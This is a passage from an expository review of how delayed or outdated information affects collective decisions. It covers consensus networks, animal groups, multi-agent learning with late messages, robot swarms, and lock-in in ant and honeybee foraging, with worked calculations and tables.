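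Larger groups agree faster in a complete network but more slowly in a ring. In a complete network with unit weights, both eigenvalues equal n, so 100 members agree ten times faster than ten do but tolerate a delay of only 0.016. A ring of 100 still tolerates a delay of 0.393, but its disagreements take about 580 time units to shrink to a tenth of their original size.

The complete network is fragile because the total pull on each member is large. With unit weights, nine neighbours pull on each member, compared with two on the ring. The last two rows of the table correct for this by dividing each weight by the member's number of neighbours. The complete network then tolerates almost twice as much delay as the ring and still agrees nearly six times faster. Its tolerance also rises slightly with size, from 1.41 for ten members towards 1.57 for very large groups. A group can therefore grow without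 becoming fragile if its members give each neighbour less weight as their number of neighbours increases.

Long-distance links also speed up agreement. In a simulation by Olfati-Saber and colleagues, 100 agents reached agreement about 22 times faster in a network with some random links than in a regular network with the same total of 300 links.

The limit π/(2λ_max) also assumes that a member's information about its own opinion is as old as its information about everyone else's. This fits a robot that takes time to process its readings or move. If only the messages are slow, a member knows its own opinion at once and the limit doesn't apply. *Well posedness and asymptotic consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (Haskovec, 2020) cites a proof that, in this case, a connected group with fixed delays reaches agreement however long the delays are.

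However, the agreed value may no longer be the average. Suppose two members have held opinions of 0 and 10 for some time before they begin to compromise. The first hears from the second three time units late, while the second hears from the first immediately. They eventually agree on 8 instead of 5, because the first member keeps responding to the second's original opinion after the second has begun to compromise. Such a group reaches agreement but loses some of the accuracy it should have gained from pooling.

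### When weaker links work better

Real opinions are noisy even after a group has agreed. Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays*, added random disturbances of strength D to every member's opinion and measured how far opinions then spread around their average. Without delay, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has a variance of D/λ, so stronger links always keep the group closer together. With a delay, stronger links help only until λτ reaches about 0.73, where the pattern's variance reaches its minimum of about 3.1Dτ. A group of n members has n − 1 such patterns, and the variance of its opinions is the sum of the patterns' variances divided by n. No network can therefore have a variance below (n − 1)/n times 3.1Dτ, which is 2.8Dτ for ten members and close to 3.1Dτ for a large group. Hod (2010), in *Analytic treatment of the network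 synchronization problem with time delays*, later derived the limit analytically.

In the complete network of ten with unit weights and a delay of 0.15, λτ is 1.5, just below the point at which the swings start to grow. Members still roughly agree, but the variance of their opinions is about 17Dτ, compared with 6.6Dτ on the ring. Halving every weight in the complete network reduces its variance to 2.8Dτ, below the ring's. This adjustment helps the complete network most because all its non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so one choice of weight suits every pattern of disagreement.

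Members can also weaken their links by communicating less often. Hunt and colleagues simulated 100 members in a network with hubs and set the delay 20 percent above the limit. Opinions drifted apart exponentially when members adjusted to one another at every opportunity, but the group stabilised when they skipped enough adjustments. Opinions drifted apart more slowly when members never adjusted than when they always did.

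These calculations cover only how well members agree with one another. They don't give the whole response lag, because members could all agree on something out of date.

### Why large groups keep their direction

Adoption delay depends on how readily a group gives up what it is doing, and larger animal groups change direction less often. Buhl and colleagues put young locusts in a ring-shaped arena, where they marched together either clockwise or anticlockwise. *Locust Collective Motion and Its Modeling*, a 2015 review, reports that larger groups spent more time marching in a common direction and rarely reversed. *A multi-scale review of the dynamics of collective behaviour* (Ioannou and Laskowski, 2023) reports that larger shoals of golden shiners also stay aligned more steadily.

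A group's change of direction often starts with one animal. *Identifying influential neighbors in animal flocking* analyses U-turns by small tropical fish in groups of two and five. One fish, usually near the front, turned round, and all the others followed. In locusts, many of the animals are stationary partway through a reversal, according to *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*.

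The locusts reversed without any outside cause, so the less frequent reversals in larger groups don't show that large groups are slow to respond to news. Random impulses to turn cancel out better in a large group, just as errors do in an average of many estimates. A group that reverses less often may simply be making fewer mistakes.

We can distinguish steadiness from slowness with a rough calculation. Suppose each member's impulse to turn back varies randomly at each step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the group reverses if the average impulse exceeds 0.5. Noticing a good reason to turn adds 0.7 to a member's impulse.

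| Group size | Chance of reversing per step, no reason to turn | All members notice a reason | Only four members notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 66% | 66% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 79% | 10% |
| 64 | 0.003% | 95% | 0.013% |

The group of 64 almost never turns without a reason, and it turns sooner than the small groups if every member notices a reason to turn. If only four members notice, it takes more than 7,000 steps on average to turn, compared with ten for the group of 16. In this example, adoption delay grows with group size only if the number of informed members doesn't grow too.

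This fits much of the evidence from animals and robots. In Toulet and colleagues' study, a single trained ewe often failed to lead the largest groups of sheep. The few Kilobots that found a better site had a similar problem in a large, fully connected swarm. Wild mollies did better in larger shoals, perhaps because more fish could see the attack. The calculation leaves out lock-in. It also gives every member equal influence, so it probably exaggerates the delay in species where a sudden dive or turn attracts more attention than steady swimming.

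### Accuracy limits that have nothing to do with delay

Large groups can also be less accurate than small ones for reasons unrelated to outdated information. In a model published in 2014, Albert Kao and Iain Couzin showed that small groups can be the most accurate if members partly rely on the same cue. When that cue is misleading, many members make the same mistake, and adding more members doesn't cancel the error.

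Suppose each member relies on a shared cue with probability 0.4 and otherwise on a private one. The shared cue looks the same to everyone and is right 60 percent of the time. Private cues are right 75 percent of the time, independently of one another. When the shared cue is right, each member votes correctly with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. When it is wrong, that probability falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Because this is below half, the majority in a large group is then almost certain to be wrong.

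| Group size | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 101 | 66% |
| Extremely large | 60% |

In this example, accuracy peaks at seven members, and a very large group does worse than a member deciding alone. Everyone votes at once on current information, so faster communication would not help.

Shared cues do shorten the delay needed to cancel a group's accuracy gain, because they make that gain smaller. At ε = 0.1, the break-even lag is about 1.2 steps for the group of seven and 0.7 for the group of 25. The group of 101 has no break-even lag, since it is less accurate than a lone member even with fresh votes. Researchers who saw only that large groups performed badly in a changing environment could easily mistake this effect for one caused by delay.

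A second limit arises when members decide too early. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, used a model similar to that of Karamched and colleagues to simulate groups choosing between two options. Each member makes one final choice. Once the first member chooses, those whose evidence leans the same way follow at once, and the rest may decide after seeing who followed.

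Larger groups were faster in this model. A lone member took 0.47 time units on average to decide, while members of groups of 100 took about 0.07. Individual accuracy also rose at first, from 73 percent for a lone member to 80 percent in groups of 15. Members of groups larger than about 200 were right slightly more often than the 87 percent the model predicts for an infinitely large group, so individual accuracy must peak at some finite size and then fall. The majority's choice, however, kept getting more accurate as groups grew.

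Individual accuracy falls because the first choice comes earlier in a larger group, when the others have had little time to gather evidence. If that choice is wrong, more of them are leaning the same way by chance, and they follow it. Choices are final, so those who followed can't correct the mistake when they see that many others did not.

The problem in small groups was indecision. In groups of three, 45 percent of runs left at least one member undecided after all the responses to the first choice, usually because the others' reactions had cancelled out. These members had to gather more private evidence, which took more time. In larger groups, the first undecided member to decide after this was right only about 65 percent of the time. The undecided members started with similar beliefs, and the one with the most extreme belief tended to decide first.

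Bate and colleagues acknowledge that assuming members observe everyone instantly becomes less realistic as groups grow. But in the model, members of very large groups lose accuracy because they respond too quickly, and a short wait before following the first choice would probably help them.

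## Can a late message do harm?

A late message is less useful than a fresh one, but it is not obvious how it could be worse than no message. The receiver can ignore the message and make any decision it could have made without it. Its best decision with the message is therefore at least as good as its best decision without it, however old the message is.

This argument assumes an ideal receiver, who knows the message's age, gives it the right weight, does not have to wait for it or give up anything to get it, and remains free to act alone. A late message can do harm only if one of these conditions fails. The break-even lag, for example, exists because its calculation assumes that the group must act on its old votes.

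### How old a useful report can be

Suppose a member wants to estimate a quantity x that varies around zero with variance 1. Values of x that are k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. The member's own observation of x is current but has noise of variance 1. A colleague's report has noise of variance only 0.1, but it is k steps old.

The mean squared error of the best estimate from a single reading is 1 minus the squared correlation between the reading and the present x. For the member's own observation, which has a total variance of 2, this is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The report has a total variance of 1.1 and a covariance of 0.9^k with the present x, so its error is

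v = 1 − 0.81^k/1.1.

A report k steps old is better than the member's own observation if v is below 0.5, which requires 0.81^k > 0.55, or k < 2.8. The report is therefore better until it is two steps old and worse from three steps on.

But the member doesn't have to choose between them. The noise in its own observation is independent of the report, so the reciprocals of the two variances add, and the error of the best combined estimate is

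1/(1/v + 1) = v/(1 + v).

This is less than v, and also less than 0.5 because v is always below 1. However old the report is, combining the two sources is better than using either alone, although a very old report adds almost nothing.

| Age of the report | Report alone | Both, age known | Both, report mistaken for new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 step | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
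| 2 steps | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 3 steps | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 5 steps | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 steps | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.08 |

### Misjudging the age

The last column of the table shows what happens when the receiving member assumes every report is new. A new report r should get ten times the weight of the member's own observation o, so the member estimates x as (10r + o)/12. If the report is really k steps old, the mean squared error is (232 − 220 · 0.9^k)/144. From four steps on, the member would do better to ignore the report. At ten steps its error is 1.08, which is worse than the error of 1 it would get by ignoring both sources and always guessing zero.

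Not knowing a report's age does much less harm than being wrong about it. Suppose reports are equally likely to be new or ten steps old, and the member knows this but can't tell which kind it has received. The best fixed weights then give an average error of 0.37, well below 0.5. The error is slightly above 0.5 when the report is old (0.53) and far below it when the report is new (0.21).

Uncertainty about age can still make other people's information useless. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) model a large population in which each newcomer sees a few earlier actions without knowing how old they are. The newcomer can then pay an amount c for a fresh signal about which of two states the world is in. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Newcomers know how often the state changes and how old actions tend to be, so on average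 they do no worse than they would alone.

However, they may do no better either. If the signal is perfect and the state rarely changes, people acting for themselves each get a payoff of 1 − c, the same as someone who sees nobody else and always buys the signal. If copying were worth more than that, everyone who saw a unanimous sample would copy instead of buying. The population would then stop reacting to changes, and copying would lose its value. A planner who could give orders would make the old actions very useful by having a tiny share of people buy the signal and the rest copy. Almost everyone would then be right almost all the time.

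### Waiting, paying and being outvoted

Waiting for a message may add more to a member's error than the message later removes. In the example, a member that ignores its own observation has an error of 1 at each step instead of 0.5, so ignoring it for three steps while waiting for a report adds 1.5 to the member's total error. The report is three steps old when it arrives, and it lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.34. Even if the member keeps using the report forever, the total reduction is only about 0.74. The member should act on its own observation while it waits and add the report when it comes. The coordinators that waited for the slowest language model had the same problem, and a quorum largely solved it.

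Any loss from reading a message matters most when the message is old. A report ten steps old lowers the error by only 0.03, so a member should not read it if the loss is greater than that. In animals the loss may be attention, as in Rahmani and colleagues' simulated flock, where members that watched their neighbours overlooked dangers.

A joint decision can harm even a member that handles messages perfectly. Suppose one of three voters sees the current situation and is right 90 percent of the time, while the other two follow the same old message, which is right 55 percent of the time. The two always vote together, so the group is also right only 55 percent of the time. The informed voter can ignore the message but is still bound by the vote. In Abofol and colleagues' three-person groups, members were in this position when they alone had noticed that the better button had changed.

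### Late messages in teams that learn

Researchers have studied late messages most directly in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares a delayed message both with no message and with a message that describes the sender's current situation.

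They define the communication gain as

gain = Q(with the sender's messages) − Q(with no messages),

where Q is the total reward the receiver can expect from now on, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. The loss from delay is the amount by which the expected total reward would be higher with timely messages, or zero if it would not be higher.

This loss is hard to measure while a team is learning, so they relate it to how much the delay changes the receiver's behaviour. Let Δ be the information gap, a standard measure of difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the receiver's action probabilities given the timely message and given the late one. If no single reward is larger than R in absolute size, then

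loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t √(Δ_t/2)],

where the sum runs over all time steps t and E stands for the average over possible courses of events. A late message that hardly changes what the receiver does can therefore cost it very little.

The bound is loose, though. With R = 1, γ = 0.96 (the value in two of the paper's tasks) and a gap of 0.02 at every step, it allows a loss of 125, although the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 50. The average gap for the paper's method was between 0.02 and 0.09 in its experiments, so the bound doesn't limit the loss at realistic gaps. It also doesn't account for cases where the changed action is just as good.

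Gao and colleagues score each possible message by its gain minus a multiple of the loss caused by its delay, which they estimate from the information gap. An agent asks a teammate for a message only if it predicts a positive score. The sender includes a forecast of what it will observe over the next few steps, and the receiver gives more weight to messages with higher scores.

This method was tested on five simulated tasks. In one, eight agents had to spread out over eight landmarks, each seeing only the three nearest landmarks and none of its teammates. In another, eight predators chased four faster prey. The other three were battles in the computer game StarCraft II, including two in which the fighting units relied on a scout to find the enemy. Each message took a random one to five steps to arrive, and episodes lasted 50 or 60 steps. The average delay was about 1.6 steps in the easiest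 setting and 4 in the hardest.

| Task | Gao and colleagues' method, short delays | Same method, long delays | Best of seven other methods, short delays | Best of seven other methods, long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (reward) | −1.70 | −1.89 | −2.08 | −2.53 |
| Predators and prey (reward) | −0.93 | −0.97 | −1.10 | −1.66 |
| Scout and 2 fighters (wins) | 88% | 63% | 63% | 49% |
| Scout and 10 fighters (wins) | 92% | 73% | 66% | 45% |
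| Large mixed battle (wins) | 89% | 82% | 72% | 59% |

In the large mixed battle without delay, their method won 89 percent of the time and the best of the others won 84 percent. Long delays therefore lowered the two methods' win rates by about 7 and 26 percentage points, respectively. Much of the advantage seems to come from the forecasts, since in the landmark task, removing them did the most damage. Forecasts helped most when they reached as far ahead as the longest delay. When they reached further, their errors outweighed the benefit.

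Knowing the age of messages wasn't enough to do well. One of the other methods, CoDe, received every message's age, which Gao and colleagues' own method did not, and still won only a quarter of the battles with ten fighters under long delays. (They had to rebuild CoDe themselves, so the original might do better.)

These results show that delay hurts performance, but not that late messages are worse than no messages, because no team was tested without them. In a smaller test that addresses this question more directly, Gao and colleagues removed one received message at a time and measured how the trained network's prediction of future reward changed. Among the 30 percent of messages with the lowest estimated gain, keeping the message lowered the prediction by an average of 0.019 in the predator task and 0.012 in the battle with ten fighters. Among the top 30 percent, keeping it raised the prediction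 by 0.088 and 0.121, respectively. Some late messages therefore probably did slight harm, though the test measured predicted rather than actual reward.

An ideal receiver would use every message with a positive gain, even if the message would have helped much more on time. Subtracting a delay penalty from the gain can make an agent reject useful messages. Yet in the battle with two fighters, teams did worse without the penalty. Perhaps the agents' estimates of the gain were too unreliable to use on their own, and the penalty made the agents suitably cautious.

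### Estimating the present from old messages

A receiver can use an old message to work out what has probably happened since, instead of discarding it. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) presents a program that does this for teams that have finished training. These teams learned with instant messages, so they treat every message as current, which is the most harmful mistake in the worked example.

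The program keeps an estimate of each teammate's state, such as its position and speed. When a message arrives, the program corrects its estimate for the moment the teammate sent it. It does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that averages a prediction with a new measurement, weighting each by how certain it is. A neural network trained on delay-free runs then predicts the changes since that moment, step by step. The agent receives the resulting estimate instead of the old message. If no message arrives, the program keeps predicting.

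In six simulated tasks, teams without the program got much worse as delays grew. The clearest case was a two-legged walking robot whose joints several agents control together. The robot failed at even the smallest delays without the program, but kept walking over a much wider range of delays with it. No agent can make the robot walk alone, so ignoring the others' messages would not have been a safe alternative. In two tasks that involved moving to landmarks and catching prey, the program did about as well as a method that trains agents for delay from the start.

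How well this works depends on how predictable the teammates are. A simple rule that extended each movement in a straight line worked as well as the neural network when two agents had to move an object along a narrow passage, but the rule failed for the walking robot. The network's predictions were worst in the landmark and prey tasks, because an agent's next move depends partly on intentions others can't see.

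Predicting from an old message can also increase the error. Suppose a teammate moving at 2 units per step reports its position, and the report arrives six steps later. The raw report is 12 units off whether the teammate kept going or turned round just after reporting. A prediction that assumes it kept going is exact in the first case but 24 units off in the second. In an environment that switches at random, the receiver can work out how much less to trust an old report, but can't predict whether a switch has happened.

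Mednikov and Gal's method also requires that every message include the time it was sent and that messages from the same teammate arrive in order. Without reliable time stamps, the program could not calculate how far ahead to predict.

### Discarding old evidence

Information can also become outdated after it arrives, if members keep counting it. Suppose a robot has collected 300 samples of a floor on which 70 percent of the tiles are white, about 210 of them white and 90 black. If the share of white tiles then drops to 30 percent, the robot needs another 300 samples before its two counts are equal, even though every new sample is current.

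Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, gave simulated robots a way to notice such a change and start counting again. Each robot compares every new sample C, which is 1 for white and 0 for black, with its current estimate f of the share of white tiles. It keeps a running total

S ← max(0, S + C − f − δ)

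to detect a rise in that share and a similar total to detect a fall. With δ = 0.05, the total tends to drift back to zero as long as nothing changes. If the share rises by 0.4, the total grows by about 0.35 per sample. When it passes a threshold, the robot deletes its old counts.

A higher threshold makes false alarms less likely but slows detection. By the paper's formulas, allowing a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm over an expected 1,000 samples gives a threshold of about 9.4, which the robot reaches about 27 samples after a change of 0.4. Reducing that chance to 0.5 percent raises the threshold to about 22 and the detection time to about 62 samples.

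The researchers used the 60 percent setting to compare their detector with two earlier methods in swarms of five robots that all shared their samples. When white and black swapped between 70 and 30 percent, the new detector found the change after 20 seconds on average. An older method without a separate change detector took 93 seconds, and another that stores every sample and repeatedly searches them for a change took 21. For a swap between 55 and 45 percent, the three methods took 131, 269 and 93 seconds, respectively.

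Fast detection led to many false alarms. Even for the largest change, only 65 percent of the new detector's alarms were real, compared with 20 percent for the method that stores every sample. Each false alarm makes a robot throw away good evidence. In other simulations the share of white tiles stayed the same, but the tiles became larger or formed clusters. Robots then took several samples in a row from the same patch and mistook the run for a change, even with the 0.5 percent setting. The problem was smaller when robots that noticed such runs travelled further between samples.

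When eight robots could communicate only over three body lengths, the new detector took 62 seconds instead of 20 to notice the largest change. More communication seems to have helped here, unlike in Talamali and colleagues' experiments, probably because these robots shared raw samples rather than opinions. Sharing raw samples also kept Kong and colleagues' simulated groups from suddenly locking in.

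### Old news inside new messages

A robot can easily delete samples it knows are old, but old information is harder to remove when a message that arrives promptly mixes it with new information. *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) studies this problem in a network whose members estimate a changing quantity. Each member combines its own noisy reading of the present with its neighbours' estimates from one step earlier, using the weights that minimise its own error. No member does worse than it would with its current reading alone, as the argument about the ideal receiver predicts, but the group can learn far less than it should.

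Their main example has a source that always knows the true state, many news outlets and a public. The outlets hear from the source one step late and also take their own noisy readings. The public hears from the outlets another step late. Suppose the state rises from 10 to 20 and every outlet weights its own reading and the source's old announcement equally. Errors in the readings cancel out across many outlets, so the average report is 15. The public can't tell whether the state has just risen from 10 to 20 or has been 15 all along, and more outlets of the same kind would not help.

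Outlets of different quality would. Suppose half of them have better instruments and give their own readings a weight of 0.8, while the others still use 0.5. The better outlets now report 18 on average and the others 15. If A and B are these two averages, the latest state the outlets measured is

(0.5A − 0.2B)/0.3 = (9 − 3)/0.3 = 20.

The public gives the less accurate outlets a negative weight to subtract old news, because their reports contain more of it. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this subtraction works in a broad class of large random networks if members have enough neighbours with readings of different quality. Making one member's readings much less precise can even help everyone, including that member.

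When all members have equally good readings, the loss can be large. Suppose the state changes by a random amount with variance 1 at each step, readings have a noise variance of 10, and every member of a very large group shares its estimates with all the others. The paper's equations then give the errors below, for comparison with that of a lone member who remembers all its past readings.

| Situation | Weight on own reading | Mean squared error |
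|---|---|---|
| Lone member with memory | 0.27 | 2.70 |
| Group, each member minimises its own error | 0.21 | 2.10 |
| Group, best common weight | 0.29 | 1.86 |
| Group, members mistake estimates for independent readings | 0.09 | 4.84 |
| Members know the previous state exactly | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A very large group could in principle work out the previous state almost exactly, so pooling could reduce the error from 2.70 to 0.91. Members who each minimise their own error achieve only about a third of that reduction.

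The members would all do better with a weight of 0.29 on their own readings, because each member's estimate would then give the others more new information. But none has a reason to change alone. A member that moves from 0.21 to 0.29 while the others stay at 0.21 raises its own error from 2.10 to 2.18. If everyone else uses 0.29, a member can cut its error from 1.86 to 1.68 by lowering its own weight to 0.17. Members that each minimize their own error therefore rely too much on old information, much as the members of Torney and colleagues' simulated groups evolved to copy too much.

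The harm is much greater if members misunderstand what they receive. Members who treat their neighbours' estimates as independent readings think the average shows the previous state exactly, so they give their own readings a weight of only 0.09. That weight would be right if the belief were true, but the average contains information from many steps back. Their error is 4.84, well above that of the lone member with memory. Accurate time stamps would not prevent this harm, because all the messages here arrive after one step and every member already knows when they were sent.

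Members can avoid much of this loss by remembering an earlier estimate. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2011) had already shown that when each member uses the weights that are best for itself, every member can end up less accurate than with weights chosen for the group. The paper also let each member store one number, its best estimate of the state one step earlier. If a member of the public remembers that the old state was 10 and knows that the outlets give the old state half the weight, it can work out from a report of 15 that the new reading is 20. When everyone is connected to everyone else, storing this number makes the members as accurate as any weighted combination of the available information could.

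Real people may partly correct the problem without trying to. Dasaratha and colleagues cite Weizsäcker, who reviewed laboratory experiments and found that people trust their own information more than is best for them. In a changing environment, that habit could make the whole group more accurate.

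## Do ants, honeybees and people get stuck on old choices?

So far, most of the evidence for lock-in has come from models and robots. To test for it in living groups, researchers can let a group settle on one option and then either add a better one or swap the quality of two options. In such tests, some ant colonies keep using the worse food source until the experiment ends, while honeybee colonies usually move to the better one. The results for people depend on what they can see and how they are paid.

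### How a trail strengthens itself

In many ant species, a forager that has found food lays pheromone on her way home. Other ants follow the trail, feed and add their own pheromone, so a busy trail attracts more ants and becomes stronger.

A simplified calculation shows how this can shut out a better source. Suppose the ants forage in rounds, and the pheromone from each round guides the next and then evaporates. Each ant returning from the new source lays r times as much pheromone as one returning from the old source. If z times as many ants visit the old source as the new one, the old trail is z/r times as strong.

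Let z be the ratio of ants using the old food source to ants using the new one, and suppose the new source is r times as good, with r above 1. If ants choose trails in proportion to their strength, the ratio in the next round is z/r. It shrinks every round, so the better source always wins eventually. But if the choice depends on the square of a trail's strength, much as in Kong and colleagues' ant model, the next ratio is (z/r)², which is smaller than z only if z is below r². With r = 3, the new source therefore needs more than one ant in ten to win.

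| Round | Share at the new source, proportional response | Share at the new source, squared response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.03% |

The order in which the sources appear matters only in the second case. If both appear at the same time, z starts near 1 and the better source wins under either response.

### Five species of ants

In *Le recrutement de masse*, a paper for a 1987 conference, Beckers, Deneubourg and Pasteels compared how five ant species respond to a better food source. They gave each colony a weak sugar solution, waited until the number of ants feeding there levelled off, and then added a solution ten times as concentrated.

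| Species | How foragers recruit others | Response to the better source |
|---|---|---|
| *Lasius niger*, the black garden ant | By trail | Stayed with the weak solution |
| *Iridomyrmex humilis*, the Argentine ant | By trail | Stayed with the weak solution |
| *Tetramorium caespitum* | By leading small groups, then by trail | Switched |
| *Myrmica sabuleti* | By leading small groups, then by trail | Switched |
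| *Leptothorax unifasciatus* | By leading one nestmate at a time | Used both about equally |

When *Lasius niger* and *Tetramorium caespitum* colonies received both solutions at the same time, they preferred the richer one. *Lasius niger* could therefore tell the two apart, and its failure to switch depended on the trail it had already built.

Some *Lasius niger* foragers found the richer solution and laid a trail to it, but ants leaving the nest followed the stronger trail to the weak solution. The colony was therefore slow to adopt the richer source rather than slow to signal it. This is the clearest case of lock-in in these experiments, although the foragers on the old trail had not tasted the richer solution themselves.

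A *Tetramorium* forager can recruit nestmates to a new food source despite the old trail because she remembers where she fed and leads a few of them there. The first groups set out about ten minutes after foragers returned from the food. Once enough ants knew the way, a trail replaced the leaders, and the richer source drew more ants. In the calculation above, leaders would raise the new source's share past one in ten before its trail had to compete with the old one.

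Pairs of *Leptothorax* ants, one leading the other, soon reached the richer solution, but foragers already using the weak one kept returning to it. Beckers and colleagues attribute this to each forager's loyalty to a source it knows, so a colony can be slow to change even when its members copy one another very little. They did not test solitary ants, so it is unclear whether a *Lasius* forager with no trail to follow would have done better than the colony.

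The size of the improvement matters too. De Biseau, Deneubourg and Pasteels (1991), in *Du recrutement alimentaire aux décisions collectives*, found that *Myrmica sabuleti* colonies switched to a 1-molar sugar solution from a 0.1-molar one but not from a 0.5-molar one. This fits the squared response. If ants from the new source laid twice as much pheromone instead of three times as much, the new source would need one ant in five to win instead of one in ten.

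Staying with the weaker source may do less harm in nature than in the laboratory. A few *Lasius* foragers kept visiting the richer solution throughout, and Beckers and colleagues suggest that they serve as a memory of it and can redirect the colony if its main source runs out. Strong commitment can also help when food sources are large and lasting, such as the aphid colonies from which *Lasius* ants collect honeydew.

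Even the Argentine ant can adapt to some changes. Sakiyama and Wada (2025), in *Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants*, cite work showing that it lays new trails when high-quality food moves. This is probably an easier problem, since ants have no reason to renew the trail to a source that has gone. Talamali and colleagues' robots also left a site more easily when it had disappeared than when it was still good.

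### Ants that miss the trail

An ant that loses the trail may come across a food source the colony is neglecting. Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues (2009), in *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments*, argue that such randomness helps colonies respond to change. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, a study of slime moulds, attributes the benefit to general mathematical properties of self-reinforcing choices rather than to anything specific to ants.

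The trail calculation gives a rough estimate of how much noise a colony needs. The response is still squared and r is still 3, but a fixed share of the ants now ignore the trails and choose a source at random. At first, no ants visit the new source.

| Ants choosing at random | What happens | Final share at the better source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No ant ever goes there | 0% |
| 5% | The new trail stays too weak to win | 4% |
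| 10% | A majority switches in the seventh round | 95% |
| 50% | A majority switches in the third round | 74% |

Too little noise keeps the colony stuck on its old choice, and too much sends many ants to the worse source even after the colony has switched. Prasetyo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they let robots change opinion at random.

Noise may not be the only reason real colonies stay flexible. The big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, appears to use two pheromones. It lays a long-lasting, weakly attractive one while exploring and a shorter-lived, strongly attractive one after finding food. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) list both noise and the two pheromones as possible explanations for this species' flexibility and consider the question unsettled.

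### Crowding at the old source

Grüter and colleagues used *Lasius niger*, the species that had failed to switch in the earlier experiment, to test another way out of lock-in. If a feeding place is full of ants, new arrivals get nothing and may look elsewhere, however strong the trail. This is negative feedback, in which an option becomes less attractive as more ants choose it.

The researchers used six colonies of 2,400 to 4,700 workers. A T-shaped path led from the nest to two feeders about 30 centimetres apart. Each feeder was a sealed dish of sugar solution with small holes underneath, and up to eight ants could drink at each hole at once. The second feeder appeared 15 minutes after the ants began using the first. It held the same solution but had three times as many holes.

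When the first feeder had one hole and the second had three, on average most foragers had moved to the second within ten minutes. When the feeders had nine and 27 holes, most ants stayed at the first until the end of the 90-minute trial. With three and nine holes, the result was in between.

Evaporation can't explain the ten-minute switch, because this ant's trails last at least 40 to 60 minutes. Ants that left a crowded feeder without drinking were about 3.2 times as likely as successful ones to walk towards the other feeder. They didn't need information from other ants to do this, so crowding helped the colony avoid both the transmission delay and the adoption delay. Ants usually found the second feeder within three minutes, which leaves around seven minutes for the rest of the colony to follow.

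The colonies that stayed were not necessarily making a mistake. A feeder with nine holes has room for about 72 ants, and the sugar was equally concentrated at both feeders, so most foragers would have gained very little by moving. The uncrowded trials are therefore weaker evidence of lock-in than Beckers and colleagues' experiment, in which the new food was much richer. Grüter and colleagues didn't test ants on their own either.

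Their computer simulation separated the effects of crowding and evaporation. It had 500 ants, with room for eight at the old source and 24 at the new one. Most foragers were at the new source 215 seconds after it appeared. The old branch still had more pheromone until 474 seconds, so the stronger new trail resulted from the switch rather than causing it. The colony switched even when pheromone never evaporated, though faster evaporation made it switch sooner.

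Crowding makes a colony switch only if there are enough ants to fill the old source and those that find no room there can find the new one. In the simulation, colonies with fewer than about 150 foragers stayed at the old source even when it had room for only eight. When it had room for 72, a colony needed more than about 2,000 foragers to switch. Unlike in Talamali and colleagues' fully connected robot swarms, larger groups were more flexible here, because each extra ant made the old source less rewarding. When the two sources were about two metres apart, colonies of 500 no longer switched, because ants wandering at random seldom reached the new one.

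Other ants limit a trail's growth through their signals. According to *The Bayesian superorganism*, Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches with a repellent pheromone that lasts more than twice as long as their short-lived attractive pheromone. *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow* reports that black garden ants lay pheromone less often when they meet nestmates on the trail or at the food. The review *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* adds that short-lived trails suit food that soon disappears, while long-lived trails suit food that lasts or returns. An ant species therefore has no single best rate of pheromone evaporation, just as a group has no single best social weight.

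### Honeybees that check old sources

Honeybee foragers recruit one another with the same waggle dance that scouts use for nest sites. A forager knows only her own nectar source and judges it without comparing it with others. As with nest sites, she dances more for a better source, and she is also less likely to abandon it. Good sources therefore gain recruits and poor ones lose visitors, which shifts the colony towards the better sources.

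Dances also create positive feedback, but Grüter and colleagues note that bees respond to dances more proportionally than ants respond to pheromone. In the trail calculation, a colony with a proportional response always ends up favoring the better source. Consistent with this, honeybee colonies can use two identical feeders evenly, and can send more foragers to a better feeder that appears later, even without crowding.

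When field experiments switched the quality of feeders, honeybee colonies moved their foragers to the better one but were relatively slow to adapt, according to *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* (Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick, 2019). The experiments included only a few switches, so Bidari and colleagues suspect that the bees may not have had time to adjust how much they relied on one another.

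Granovskiy, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *How dancing honey bees keep track of changes*, examined two ways a colony could notice that a feeder had improved. Foragers still using the feeder can dance more. Bees that have stopped using it, known as inspectors, can also return occasionally and resume foraging if they find good nectar. In field experiments, the researchers manipulated the information bees could get from dances. Colonies without this information could still switch between feeders, wherever the feeders stood. When quality changed often, inspectors provided the rapid response, while dances contributed over a longer period.

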